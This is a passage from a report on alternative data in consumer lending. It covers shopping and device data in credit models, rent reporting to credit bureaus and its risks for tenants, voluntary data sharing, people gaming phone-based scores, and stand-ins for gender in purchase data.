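The grocery data likewise added more for people without a credit score, whom the lender would otherwise have judged mostly on facts such as income and occupation. Depending on the model, it raised AUC by 0.031 to 0.077 for them and by 0.004 to 0.025 for those who had a score. Among people with a score, grocery data alone predicted about as well as the score alone, but the two overlapped enough that using both was only a little better than using one.

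Lee and colleagues measured both what people bought and how regularly they shopped, and found that habits provided most of the signal for predicting repayment. Cardholders who paid on time tended to shop on the same day of the week, spend similar amounts each month and return to the same brands. Buying cigarettes and energy drinks was associated with missed payments, and buying fresh milk and vinegar dressings with prompt ones. Three receipts are too few to measure a habit, so predictions for occasional customers are likely to be weak.

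A lender could use receipts to make its first decision about a borrower and then stop collecting them, because its own records soon become a better basis for decisions.

### What happens to approvals

In Peru, Lee and colleagues simulated card approvals before and after adding shopping data. The starting point for people without a history already included their record of paying utility bills, as Roddel (2025), in *No credit history?*, explains, so any gain comes on top of that. The lender approved about 16 percent of them at first. What the shopping data changed depended on what the lender chose to hold constant:

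- With the same cutoff on the score, approvals rose from 15.5 to 47.8 percent.
- With the same target for the default rate, they rose from 15.6 to 31.3 percent.
- With the same number of approvals, the default rate among first-time borrowers fell from 4.74 to 3.31 percent.

A lender can use better predictions to approve more customers or to reduce defaults. A fixed cutoff produces the most approvals because it lets in many people whose risk is only just acceptable, so the approved group can become riskier. This probably explains the "modest increase in defaults" mentioned in *No credit history?*, an article on the study republished by the radio station AM 920 The Answer. The 31 percent figure is the better measure of wider access because the lender reaches it without accepting more defaults.

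For applicants with a credit history, approvals fell from 87.5 to 84.5 percent, though Lee and colleagues describe the rate as largely unchanged at around 88 percent. For 1,000 applicants in the study's mix, these rates mean the lender approves about 60 more people without a credit history (119 instead of 59) at the same default rate, and about 19 fewer people with one. The exchange is favorable, but some people are refused who would otherwise have been approved, and Rice Business's account mentions the risk of refusing someone over a single unusual purchase.

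Both movements fit the rough rule from the thousand-applicant example. Most people without a history started above the cutoff because the lender couldn't tell them apart, and better information moved the safe ones below it. Most people with a history were already below the cutoff, so better information mainly identified a few who were too risky to be there.

The grocery study simulated a lender that screened applicants with ordinary data, then used grocery data to check those it had approved, so the grocery data could only lead to more refusals. This second check raised profit per applicant by 1.46 percent among people without scores, by refusing more future defaulters, and by 0.025 percent among people with scores. Using the same data to reconsider refused applicants might have widened access. Anyone reading a vendor's test should check at which stage the new data entered the decision.

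Upstart's figures are harder to interpret because people quote them with different denominators. Suppose 1,000 people with low scores apply for a loan. A traditional model would approve 200 and refuse 800. A new model approves 160 of the 800 and 140 of the 200, or 300 in all. It approves 20 percent of the people the traditional model would refuse, and it raises total approvals by 50 percent. Of its borrowers, 53 percent are people the traditional model would refuse. These percentages all describe the same decisions, but none shows that the new model refuses 60 people the traditional model would approve.

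The journal version of *Invisible Primes* found that Upstart approved 15 to 30 percent of the low-score applicants whom traditional models refused, and offered them lower rates. The 2022 version found that about 25 percent of Upstart's borrowers with scores under 660 would have failed the traditional test. Upstart (2025) advertises 43 percent more approvals than a hypothetical traditional model, based on its 2024 data.

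The comparison model matters at least as much, because a vendor can report a larger gain by choosing a cruder one. Di Maggio and colleagues based theirs on a version that Upstart had developed with the CFPB for regulatory reporting. They also tried a large bank's much simpler grid, which used little besides credit score and existing debt and would have rejected every Upstart borrower with a score under 660.

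The people who lost out under Upstart's model were older, had longer credit histories, and were less likely to have a college degree. Those who borrowed elsewhere later did worse than Upstart's own customers, including on credit card payments. This supports the model's ranking on average, but the comparison leaves out applicants who found no other lender.

### Separate models for women and men

A model trained on all customers learns most from the larger group, and 62 percent of RappiCard's customers were men. Lee and Yang (2024) suggest that women in many countries get less credit partly because they deal less with formal lenders and so leave less data. Without collecting new data, Chioda and colleagues trained one model on women and another on men. The original model already had each person's gender as an input, but separate models can give any behavior a different weight for women than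 for men.

Chioda and colleagues set the cutoff at a 20 percent predicted chance of default. The women's model approved 12.3 percent of the women whom the combined model refused, and refused 4.0 percent of the women whom the combined model approved. The share of women approved rose from 54.2 to 57.7 percent, while the men's share hardly changed. The researchers describe the added women as low-risk and the change as having little downside, since the overall AUC fell only from 0.752 to 0.750 and the default rate among approved customers rose only from 9.8 to 10.2 percent.

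That small rise is larger than it looks, because it comes from a small number of people. Per 10,000 customers in the study's mix, the separate models approve about 120 more people, which adds about 34 defaulters. The net additional borrowers default at a rate of about 28 percent, or between roughly 24 and 33 percent allowing for rounding in the published figures. Even the low end is above the lender's own 20 percent cutoff. The AUC for women also fell slightly, from 0.744 to 0.740. So the women's model doesn't seem to have identified safe borrowers whom the combined model missed. It probably slightly underestimated the default risk of women near the cutoff, and the lender could have approved as many women by openly raising the cutoff for them.

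Running the usual bias check on women under each model would settle this. Blattner and Nelson's separate models for low-income and minority applicants also did little to improve accuracy.

The later slides move the gender result to an appendix, still with the 2024 numbers, and the abstract of the journal version (Blumenstock, Chioda and colleagues, 2026) omits it. The abstract instead compares predicting default with predicting profit. The slides reported that a model predicting default earned more, partly because profit is hard to predict (an AUC of 0.598), while the journal abstract reports that the two earned similar amounts. Both versions support the same advice for lenders, which is to predict default, since doing so is simpler and does not reduce earnings.

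Whether a lender may use separate models depends on the country. US law bars lenders from using gender in a credit model. Mexico allows it, and since 2021 has required banks to set aside smaller reserves for loans to women.

### Simulated approvals and real ones

The 12.3 percent in Mexico refers only to women who already had a card. RappiCard's hand-written rules had chosen everyone in the data, and the models only decided which of them they would have kept. About 550,000 refused applicants have no repayment results, so the study can't show how many of them a better model would let in. Chioda and colleagues acknowledge this. They say the company planned to use their model for real decisions and later give cards to a random sample of the people it would reject, which a lender needs to do to test its refusals.

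The approvals in Peru are also simulated, but with better evidence about people the lender refused. Roddel explains that the national credit registry shows how some of them repaid other lenders. The registry still has no results for people whom every lender refused, and those who found credit elsewhere were probably safer borrowers than the rest. The true gain for all newcomers could be smaller than the simulated one.

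Upstart's approvals were real, and only the refusals by a traditional model are hypothetical. But most of its customers borrowed to refinance credit card debt, so they already had credit. Better data gave people access to products that are not all equally worth having. Upstart's average loan was about $11,700 at an annual cost of 22 percent. RappiCard's average credit limit was about 4,600 pesos, at an average interest rate of 78 percent a year. The company didn't charge safer customers less.

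### Which source to try first

The choice depends first on which data a lender can get for its applicants, and then on how well the data predicts repayment. In the studies from Mexico and Peru and the Asian grocery study, the card issuer belonged to the same business group as a retailer or delivery app, so it could match customer records at little cost. Lee and colleagues note that US banks and retailers are usually separate, so an American lender would have to buy receipts or persuade applicants to share them. It might do better with bank-account data, which reveals some of the same habits.

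Device traces are the easiest to test, since anyone who applies online supplies them. They added the most in Mexico, but an applicant can change an email address in minutes, so lenders that rely on them need to watch for gaming. Education and employment data is nearly as easy to get, because applicants can enter it on the form. The evidence for it comes from people who already have credit scores, and it favors graduates with salaries. For lenders that can get it, shopping data has the strongest evidence of raising approvals among people with no credit history. Phone records are the hardest to recommend without a local trial, because results differ so much between countries.

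The table compares the four studies that estimated effects on approvals.

| Study | Had a credit score or history | Data added | Effect | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chioda and colleagues, Mexico | No score | Delivery orders, device traces | AUC of 0.752; separate gender models approve 12.3% of women the combined one refused | Simulated, on real cardholders |
| Lee and colleagues, Peru | 62% had a history | Shop purchases | Approvals without a history rise from 16% to 31–48% | Simulated |
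| Lee and colleagues, Asia | About half had a score | Grocery purchases | AUC without a score rises by 0.031–0.077 | Simulated, and could only add refusals |
| Di Maggio and colleagues, United States | All had a score | Education, employment, device | 15–30% of low-score applicants refused by traditional models get loans | Real approvals, hypothetical refusals |

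## Adding rent payments to credit records

When a landlord reports a rent payment to a credit bureau, the payment goes into the tenant's credit file, and any lender or other landlord that later checks the file can see it. A late payment can stay there for up to seven years. By contrast, a lender that buys shopping or phone data uses it for its own decisions.

For a long time, few landlords could easily report rent payments to the credit bureaus, so rent usually appeared in a tenant's file only after a landlord had sent an unpaid debt to a collection agency (Toh 2026, *Building Credit with Rent Data*, Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City). Scoring companies then released models that count reported rent, VantageScore 3.0 in 2013 and FICO Score 9 in 2014, and companies such as Esusu began selling rent-reporting services to landlords and tenants.

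### The choices in a rent-reporting program

Rent-reporting programs can be automatic or opt-in. Most US landlords may report rent without the tenant's consent but must tell the tenant. Few tenants join opt-in programs. TurboTenant, a company that makes software for landlords, had 176,836 landlords supplying data but only 16,677 tenants signed up for reporting, according to GlobeSt's *Rent Reporting Emerges as a Must-Have Amenity for Credit-Conscious Renters* (2025). The company blames a lack of awareness, but it also charges tenants $4.99 a month.

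Somebody has to pay for the service. Many companies charge $7 to $9 a month, according to NCLC's *Even the Catch-22s Come with Catch-22s* (2024), a paper from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers. Fannie Mae, one of two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from US lenders, covered the cost for 12 months in a pilot that ended in June 2025. (The other is Freddie Mac.)

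The program must also settle what to send. Positive-only reporting sends just the on-time payments, while full-file reporting sends late ones too.

The effect depends on which score a lender uses. Suppose the renter with no file has a landlord who starts reporting her rent. She could have a VantageScore after one month and a FICO score after six, but only from FICO 9 or later. If her car lender uses an older FICO version, it will still have no score for her, however long she pays rent.

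### The Urban Institute's trial

In June 2025 the Urban Institute, a US research organization, published *Evaluating Rent Reporting as a Pathway to Build Credit*, which it described as the first randomized study of rent reporting. The institute's partners included Esusu, which sells rent reporting, and the credit bureau TransUnion. The researchers recruited 269 tenants at six subsidized properties in 2021 and 2022 and randomly assigned them to two groups. TransUnion began receiving the first group's on-time payments immediately and the second group's four months later.

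Reporting rent payments raised the share of tenants with a VantageScore by 12 percentage points, according to GlobeSt. Sources differ on how much it affected near-prime scores (601 or above). Harati (2025), in *Rent Reporting Can Positively Impact Credit Visibility and Credit Scores Among Renters*, says reporting made a near-prime score 25 percent more likely. Warden, in *Renting Before Buying?*, quotes the institute as saying that the share with near-prime scores or better rose by 25 percentage points. If the share started at 40 percent, the first figure would bring it to 50 percent and the second to 65 percent.

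If both results cover the same tenants, at most 12 of the 25 points came from tenants getting their first score, and the rest came from tenants who already had one. So the trial may be better evidence about repairing low scores than about people with no file.

The trial found no significant effect on the chance of a prime score (661 or above). With about 135 people in each group, an effect would have to be roughly 10 to 12 points to be statistically significant, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

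The two groups could also be compared for only four months, because after that both had their rent in the bureau's files. A tenant with no other account couldn't have earned a FICO score in that time, unless the service also reported earlier months. The 12-point gain may therefore depend on VantageScore's looser minimum requirements. The tenants were volunteers, who probably expected to pay on time, and pandemic rent relief and eviction protections may have helped them do so. A program that enrolled every tenant in 2026 could get worse results.

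A higher score could save these tenants a lot of money. GlobeSt, citing the New York Times, reports that the average interest rate on a $27,000 used-car loan is 18.6 percent for FICO scores of 501 to 600 and 13.3 percent for scores of 601 to 660. The lower rate saves about $76 a month, or $4,600 over five years. But the trial measured VantageScores, so a tenant whose VantageScore reached 601 would get the lower rate only if the score the lender uses also rose.

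### How many renters could gain

The trial covered only volunteers in subsidized housing, so Toh used the Federal Reserve's 2024 household survey to estimate what reporting could do for US renters in general. The survey asked people to rate their own credit score and say whether they had fallen behind on rent. About 40 percent of renters rated their score good or excellent, and Toh assumes that they have thick files, which rent payments would hardly affect. The other 59.9 percent rated it fair or worse, didn't know it or didn't answer, and Toh treats them as having a thin file or none. Of these, 71.6 percent had not fallen behind on rent, so by this estimate 42.9 percent of all renters could gain a good deal. The remaining 17 percent had fallen behind. They could gain modestly if landlords reported only on-time payments, and some would lose if landlords reported everything.

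The 43 percent is the share of people who fit a description, since no one calculated credit scores with and without rent to get these figures. As evidence that people rate their own credit accurately, Toh notes that 58.2 percent of all consumers chose good or excellent, close to the share who have near-prime scores or better. That supports the total but doesn't show that the right people are in each group.

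The bigger weakness is inferring from a low score that someone has a thin file. Someone with six accounts and two old defaults has a low score but plenty of data, and a year of rent payments would add little to that record. Toh acknowledges this and calls the 60 percent who could be affected an upper bound.

Toh then separates renters with unmet credit needs. These are renters who were refused credit or got less than they asked for, wanted credit but didn't apply, or borrowed from lenders outside the mainstream.

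| Out of 100 renters | Could gain a lot | Could gain a little, or lose | Little change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All renters | 43 | 17 | 40 |
| With unmet credit needs | 48 | 31 | 21 |
| Without unmet credit needs | 40 | 9 | 51 |

Renters with unmet needs are more common in both of the affected groups because far fewer of them have a good score. A low score is one reason lenders refuse people, so grouping renters by whether they were refused also groups them by score. Renters with unmet needs are also more likely to have paid rent late. Among renters with a low score or none, about 40 percent of those with unmet needs had fallen behind, compared with about 18 percent of the others. A period without work could easily lead someone both to pay rent late and to use a payday lender.

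The renters who most need credit are less likely than other renters to gain a lot from full-file reporting. Among them, about three could gain a lot for every two who could gain little or lose. Among other renters, the ratio is more than four to one.

### Scores for public-housing tenants

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) tested both kinds of reporting on real rent records. In HUD's *Potential Impacts of Credit Reporting Public Housing Rental Payment Data* (2020), researchers included public-housing tenants' rent payments in credit scores from two models, FICO 9 and VantageScore 3.0. The study covered more than 9,000 households in Cook County, Louisville and Seattle, according to TransUnion.

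HUD reports that most tenants' scores rose under both positive-only and full-file reporting. More tenants had a score, and more scored above 620. But many still had subprime scores, according to MBA Newslink's *HUD Report Notes 'Credit Invisibility' Among Assisted Households*, so the added data might not get them a better loan. Toh notes that, in the same study, tenants with late payments could see sizable drops under full-file reporting but sizable gains under positive-only reporting. The drops don't show up in an average across all tenants because most people pay on time.

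*Making Rent Count*, an earlier estimate for New York City by the city's comptroller, was more optimistic about first scores. As many as 28.7 percent of tenants with rents under $2,000 would get one, and these new scores averaged 700. Among tenants who chose to report, it predicted that scores would rise for 76 percent and fall for 6 percent. Most of the increases would be 10 points or less, however, with only 19 percent of tenants gaining more. An increase that small changes a lender's decision only for someone just below a cutoff.

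A larger HUD study should produce better evidence. HUD's *Rent Reporting Informed Consent Form* describes a program that will report volunteers' rent payments for up to 24 months in public housing in six cities. The researchers may assign people by lottery and keep the comparison group's rent out of the bureaus' files throughout, which would allow a much longer comparison than the Urban Institute's four months. The form covers both positive-only and full-file programs and warns tenants that their scores could fall if they pay late or already have a very high score.

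### The case against reporting late rent

NCLC objects to full-file reporting mainly because of its effect on housing, rather than on loans. Landlords use credit reports to screen tenants, and many refuse anyone with a late rent payment on record, regardless of the reason or the applicant's credit score. NCLC quotes a lawyer who met about ten residents while volunteering at a homeless shelter. At least six were there solely because a rent problem on a credit report had kept them out of housing, though they earned enough to pay market rent. A few cases at one shelter can't show how common this is, but they show a harm that a study of credit scores would miss.

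Full-file reporting can also put pressure on tenants who have done nothing wrong. In some places tenants may legally withhold rent when a landlord won't make repairs. NCLC describes a Harlem landlord, Guardian Realty, that reported tenants who had withheld rent over rats, broken elevators and cuts to heat and hot water. Although the tenants were exercising a right, their credit reports would show only that they hadn't paid.

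NCLC therefore wants rent reporting to be opt-in and to include only on-time payments. It prefers that mortgage lenders read rent payments from an applicant's bank account, as programs at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac already do. This method requires the applicant's permission, has no monthly fee, and doesn't add a permanent entry to a file that landlords can see.

### What a record loses without late payments

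The main objection to positive-only reporting is that leaving out late payments makes the record less informative. Suppose 1,000 renters have no other credit history. 800 of them always pay on time, and 5 percent of that group would default on a loan. The other 200 sometimes pay late, and 20 percent of them would default. Full-file reporting lets a lender tell the two groups apart. If positive-only reporting makes them look the same, the lender would see every renter as having the average default risk of 8 percent.

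At a cutoff of 10 percent, the lender then approves all 1,000, including the 200 it would have refused had it seen the late payments. At a cutoff of 6 percent, it refuses all 1,000, including 800 reliable payers it would have approved under full-file reporting. Positive-only reporting can therefore lead cautious lenders to refuse the people it is supposed to help.

The scoring companies' evidence on positive-only rent data is mixed. FICO's *Has the Reporting of Rental Data to the Credit Reporting Agencies Increased?* says an important condition for including rent was that the bureaus had enough positive and negative data. But VantageScore (2025) reports that positive-only data on more than 600,000 renters helped its 4.0 model identify 11 percent more defaults. VantageScore sells the model and Esusu, which supplied the data, sells the reporting, so both gain from a good result. The finding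 is still plausible, because someone who often pays late has fewer on-time payments to report. A model that learns from those gaps recovers some of the missing information, but it also weakens the protection that positive-only reporting gives tenants.

Positive-only reporting also leaves out less than the example assumes. Landlords can still send unpaid rent to a collection agency, and the debt can then appear in the file. The payments left out are mostly late ones. Lenders lose some accuracy without them, but reporting them can keep a family from getting its next apartment. Positive-only, opt-in reporting is therefore the better default, and a lender that needs to know about late rent can ask the applicant for bank data.

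### The rules in late 2026

US rules mostly leave rent reporting to landlords. A 2020 California law requires landlords of subsidized properties with 15 or more units to offer it to tenants, and in 2024 the state extended the requirement to many market-rate landlords. HUD says the original law capped the tenant's fee at $10 a month or the actual cost. Toh describes California's rule as positive-only, but NCLC wrote in March 2024 that people had interpreted it as requiring full-file reporting. The 2024 change may explain the difference, and landlords there would need to check the current text. Credit Builders Alliance (2022), a nonprofit network, lists policy changes in Washington, D.C., in 2018 and Colorado in 2021. By the end of 2025, legislators in Missouri, North Carolina and Minnesota had proposed laws like California's.

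In 2022 the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) began moving the mortgage companies it regulates, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, to newer credit scores that count rent. A pilot of one of these scores, VantageScore 4.0, opened on May 1, 2026, and was limited to 50 lenders. On September 4, FHFA director Bill Pulte told both companies to accept the score from every lender (Once, 2026, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*).

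VantageScore 4.0 was used for more than 20 percent of the mortgages that went into securities in October, up from 5 percent in September, according to Rodriguez (2026), in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*. These are the company's own figures, and they seem inconsistent with the 9 percent that Once gives for May to August. The score was much more common in applications than in finished loans. In September, 37 percent of applications in Fannie Mae's system included a VantageScore 4.0, according to Bolivar (2026), in *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore*. Some lenders remain doubtful, and an industry veteran quoted in Once's *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules* (2026) expects it to take a long time for the score to become standard.

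Lenders may still choose the older FICO score. FICO 10T, which also counts rent, is being adopted more slowly. The FHFA aims for full adoption in September 2028, and the Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, is aiming for 2027, according to Sinnock (2026), in *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore*.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac now use one price grid for both FICO and VantageScore, so a borrower whose VantageScore falls in a better band pays less with that score. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage told Mortgage Professional America that this can save half a point, which is $1,500 on a $300,000 loan. Some of these savings may come from differences between the two scales rather than new evidence about the borrower. If lenders can compare the scores and submit the better one, some people whose rent was never reported to a credit bureau will pay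 less.

VantageScore says its model can score 33 million more adults. Nearly 5 million of them, about one in seven, are ready for a mortgage, according to Once's article on the September order. The gain for renters is smaller still because so few have their payments reported. The renter with no file could now apply to a mortgage lender whose score can count rent, but the lender would still find no record of her twelve years of payments.

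## Checking whom the added data leaves out or harms

Added data can fail to help people like the renter, and it can also leave some applicants worse off. A lender that sees bank statements from most applicants may become suspicious of the few who don't supply them, and a lender that scores phone use may reward people who know how to fake it. Total approvals can rise even when these harms occur, so a lender has to check for each one separately.

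### People missing from the new data too

Cash-flow data requires a bank account, phone data usually requires a smartphone, and shopping data requires a loyalty card or an account with an app. People with no credit file are probably less likely to have these. A source that covers 90 percent of a lender's current customers may therefore cover a far smaller share of the people the lender hopes to reach.

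Research has the same problem. Lee and Yang (2024), in *Properties of Alternative Data for Fairer Credit Risk Predictions*, used data from a conglomerate that owns a credit card company and a supermarket chain. They kept only people who had one of its credit cards, one supermarket loyalty membership and at least one purchase. That left 30,005 people, 86 percent of them men. The study didn't test predictions for people without a loyalty card. In Africa and South Asia, many lenders instead use records from mobile money and digital wallets, according to Singhal and ElShazly. These records can cover people without a bank account, but not people without a phone.

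Whether added data harms the people who don't provide it depends on how the lender treats the missing information. Suppose a lender estimates that 1,000 applicants each have a 9.5 percent chance of defaulting. Its cutoff is 10 percent, so it would approve them all. It then asks them to link a bank account, and 800 do. Among its past borrowers, 8.5 percent of those who linked an account defaulted, compared with 13.5 percent of those who didn't. A model trained on those borrowers will put the other 200 applicants above the cutoff, and the lender will refuse them.

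But the 200 may include two different groups. Suppose 100 of them have an account full of overdrafts that they don't want to show, and 18.5 percent of these people would default. The other 100 have no account and are as safe as the people who linked one. The average default rate for the 200 is still 13.5 percent, and the lender refuses 100 safe people because they had no account to link.

The lender can find this problem by comparing approvals under the old and new models for applicants without the new data. It should also record why the data is missing. If it can tell people who have no account from people who won't share one, it can keep using the old model for those with no account. Some people also have no ordinary credit file, and if they are missing from the added data too, that second gap can turn an approval into a refusal.

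### When not sharing looks like a bad sign

Suppose four people apply for a loan, and their chances of default are 4, 8, 12 and 16 percent. The lender knows these figures but not which applicant each belongs to, so it charges all four for the average risk of 10 percent. Each applicant can prove their own risk by sharing bank statements, at no cost.

The 4 percent borrower shares her data because she then pays for only a 4 percent risk. The other three have an average risk of 12 percent, so the lender charges them for that. This gives the 8 percent borrower a reason to share, which raises the average of the remaining two to 14 percent. The 12 percent borrower then shares too, and the lender can infer that the last borrower is the 16 percent risk. Although sharing is voluntary, anyone who doesn't share ends up with the same terms as the riskiest borrower.

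Economists call this unraveling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, the silent party is a salesman, and buyers assume that anything he withholds about a product is unfavorable.

The argument assumes that everyone could share if they wanted to. If some people have no bank account, and the lender knows it, not sharing is weaker evidence of high risk. The table extends the example to larger groups, in which people without accounts have the same spread of risks as everyone else. It shows the lender's estimate after everyone who gains by sharing has shared.

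| People who can't share | Who shares | Estimated risk of anyone who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| All | Nobody | 10% |
| 1 in 2 | Those at 4% and 8% | 11.3% |
| 1 in 5 | Those at 4%, 8% and 12% | 13% |
| 1 in 20 | Those at 4%, 8% and 12% | 15% |
| None | Those at 4%, 8% and 12% | 16% |

As bank accounts become more common, fewer people lack the data, but the lender judges each of them more harshly. The 1-in-20 row is closest to the United States, where 5.4 percent of households had no bank account in 2019. The lender's estimate for a person without an account whose true risk is 4 percent would rise from 10 to 15 percent. If the lender has a 10 percent cutoff, it would now refuse her instead of approving her. In practice, sharing takes some effort and people don't know exactly how their statements will look to a lender, so the process probably stops earlier than it does here.

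Competition between lenders can make the outcome worse. *Open Banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2022) analyzes a system in which banks must share a customer's transaction data with another firm if the customer agrees. In its model, a bank and an online lender each run an imperfect test of whether a borrower is safe or risky, then decide whether to offer a loan and at what rate. A lender that wins a customer has to worry that its rival saw a bad result and made no offer. The lender with the weaker test has more reason to worry, so it sometimes makes no offer even when its own test looks good, which lets the stronger lender charge more. Safe borrowers do best when the two tests are equally good.

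Before the account data is shared, the bank screens borrowers better because it has that data. Suppose its screening ability is 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the online lender's is 0.25. If sharing raises the online lender to 0.40, the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05 and competition gets tougher. If sharing raises it to 0.80, the gap grows to 0.45, and the online lender can charge high rates with little risk of being undercut.

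Letting borrowers choose whether to share their data doesn't fully protect them. Safe borrowers have little to fear from more accurate screening, so they share, as do some risky ones. Lenders then see everyone who doesn't share as riskier. If some lenders become much better than others at judging risk, sharers also face weaker competition among lenders, and all borrowers can end up worse off. Each safe borrower still shares, because withholding data alone would be even worse.

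The result that everyone loses doesn't hold if several online lenders have similar abilities. It also can't happen to people whom both lenders were already refusing, since sharing can only help them, and this group probably includes many people with no file. The result for people who never share, whom He and colleagues describe as privacy-conscious, is more robust. When both lenders were already active, these people either lose or stay where they were, whatever their own risk. A person with nothing to share would be in much the same position.

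All of this is theoretical, and *The Double-Edged Sword of Big Data and Information Technology for the Disadvantaged* (2023) notes how little research exists on open banking data and fairness. A lender can check its own behavior by comparing non-sharers' approval rates and interest rates before and after it starts asking for data. It can also compare non-sharers' predicted and actual default rates, separately for those who had no data to share.

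One safeguard is a "second look", which Lee and Yang describe as the American approach. The lender uses the added data only to reconsider people it would otherwise refuse, so nobody loses an approval by not sharing that data. But the lender can't use the data to spot bad risks among the people it already approves, and the protection lasts only as long as the lender doesn't tighten its initial approval criteria.

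Letting applicants choose whether to share their data is mostly new. Lenders get an ordinary credit report from a bureau, so the applicant can't hold back the bad parts. Lenders already treated a missing file as a reason to refuse, but they had less reason to suspect that the applicant was hiding something.

### Faking the behavior that a model scores

If sending fewer text messages improves a person's score, people who know this can send fewer. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured how much this kind of behavior damages predictions in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Participants installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use, much as lending apps do. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they scored traits such as income and intelligence instead of repayment,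 and paid people according to the score.

In the first weeks, the researchers recorded people's normal behavior. They then paid randomly chosen people to change one behavior at a time, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every call received in a week. This showed how easily people could change each behavior. Payment affected texting 49 times as strongly as it affected the number of people called during working hours.

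The researchers used these results to build a second set of scoring rules, designed to resist gaming. An ordinary rule weights the behaviors that predicted the trait in normal weeks. For the gaming-resistant rules, the researchers started from the same data, estimated how people would change each behavior once it earned them money, and chose the weights that would predict best after those changes.

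In their model, the size of the change equals the reward per action divided by a cost figure for that action, which is 0.035 for texts sent and 0.480 for calls made. The ordinary income rule took off 0.395 cents for each text and added 0.625 cents for each call, which gave the average person a reason to send about 11 fewer texts a week (0.395 ÷ 0.035) and make 1.3 more calls. The gaming-resistant rule took off only 0.107 cents per text, enough to cut about 3 texts, and kept most of the weight on calls. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) shows how the researchers explained such rules to participants in plain terms, such as "plus 5 Ksh. for every 10 calls you make."

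The predictions get worse because some people are better at gaming the rule than others. If everyone sent 11 fewer texts, the rule could correct for it by adding a constant. But someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behavior as someone at the 10th. The score then partly measures skill at gaming, and an honest applicant who doesn't know the rule looks worse beside people who do.

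In the last stage, the researchers offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) for appearing to have a certain trait, such as a high income. Some people saw the exact rule and others didn't. The table shows the typical gap between what the app paid someone and what their real trait merited, averaged over all the traits.

| | Rule hidden | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
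| Gaming-resistant rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23 percent. The disclosed gaming-resistant rule had an error 9.3 percent higher than the hidden ordinary rule and about 11 percent higher than its own hidden version. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules was not statistically significant. The predictions were also weak to begin with, since phone use explained under 3 percent of the variation in income. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to a rule they understand, but it can't show how many bad loans a lender would make as a result.

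Keeping the rule secret worked in the short run, as people who had to guess it changed their behavior in the wrong direction more often than the right one. But they had only a week at a time. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report of a fraudster who spent several months studying one lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a single day. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell refused applicants why they were refused. Retraining the model as people adapt is another common defense. In the researchers' simulations, it matched the gaming-resistant method after about four rounds, then got worse again.

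People also try to game ordinary credit scores. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the study, mentions a search that found over 50,000 websites with the phrase "hack your credit score". But someone who raises a conventional score by paying every bill on time has done what the lender wanted, while cutting back on texting doesn't make a person more likely to repay.

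Before launch, a lender can pay a few dozen people to raise their scores and record which inputs moved and how much effort it took. Asking people to guess is a poor substitute, because when the researchers asked 171 people how easily Kenyans could change each behavior, the answers correlated only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. After launch, the lender should check whether people with a given score default more often than people with that score did before.

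### Stand-ins for gender, race and neighborhood

A lender's model can end up using gender even when the lender leaves it out, because other data can stand in for it. Lee and Yang tested how often this happens with supermarket purchases. They first trained a model on conventional data such as credit scores, income and occupation. Its AUC was 0.675 for men and 0.660 for women. They then added spending on one product category at a time, for 410 categories, and measured how the gap changed and how well each category predicted the shopper's gender.

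About half of the product categories narrowed the gender gap, a quarter widened it, and the rest made no clear difference. Frozen nuggets and breaded meats widened it the most, by 70 percent, while bar soap turned it into a small gap in favor of women. Spending on feminine hygiene products predicted gender well, but so did spending on rice, canned meat, instant coffee and shampoo. A lender therefore can't remove all the stand-ins for gender by deleting only the products that are obviously for women.

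A purchase category that strongly predicts gender does not always harm women. Feminine hygiene products and canned meat predicted gender about equally well, but adding data on feminine hygiene products widened the gap, while adding data on canned meat narrowed it. A model trained on men and women together learns the average link between a purchase and default. If the purchases also indicate who is a woman, the model can learn a pattern specific to women. Whether women gain depends on whether the purchases contain more information about their repayment than about men's. The gap narrowed 84 percent of the time when a category made predictions more accurate for women, but only 52 percent of the time when it made predictions more accurate overall, so a lender has to test the groups separately.

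Checking accuracy within each group can miss some harms. In this sample, 9.7 percent of women defaulted, compared with 8.0 percent of men. Suppose a lender knows nothing about individual applicants and predicts the average default rate, 8.2 percent, for all of them. It then adds a purchase category that perfectly indicates gender and nothing else. Its predictions become 9.7 percent for every woman and 8.0 percent for every man. If the cutoff is 9 percent, the lender goes from approving everyone to refusing every woman, including the 90 percent who would repay. The AUC within each gender stays the same, so the measure Lee and Yang used wouldn't detect this harm. They acknowledge that it doesn't measure credit decisions.

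A lender can't assume that default rates will differ in this direction. Singhal and ElShazly analyzed borrower data shared by Eshandi, a lender in Zambia, and found that women score slightly higher than men. They also report that a firm in Cameroon says it finds women more reliable. In both cases, the men and women may differ in ways other than gender. Singhal and ElShazly found that most firms' models are gender-neutral by design and that gains for women are "largely incidental". A firm that has left gender out of its model and never looked at the results by gender doesn't know whether women have gained or lost.

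To run this check, a lender first tries to predict a protected trait, such as gender or race, from the added data. Then, at its real cutoff, it compares approvals across groups and compares each group's predicted defaults with its actual defaults. Many lenders may not collect gender or race, which makes this harder. Lee and Yang could do it only because the conglomerate had asked for gender in a separate membership program. Other researchers estimate race, with some errors, from names and addresses, and a lender could commission an outside study that does the same.

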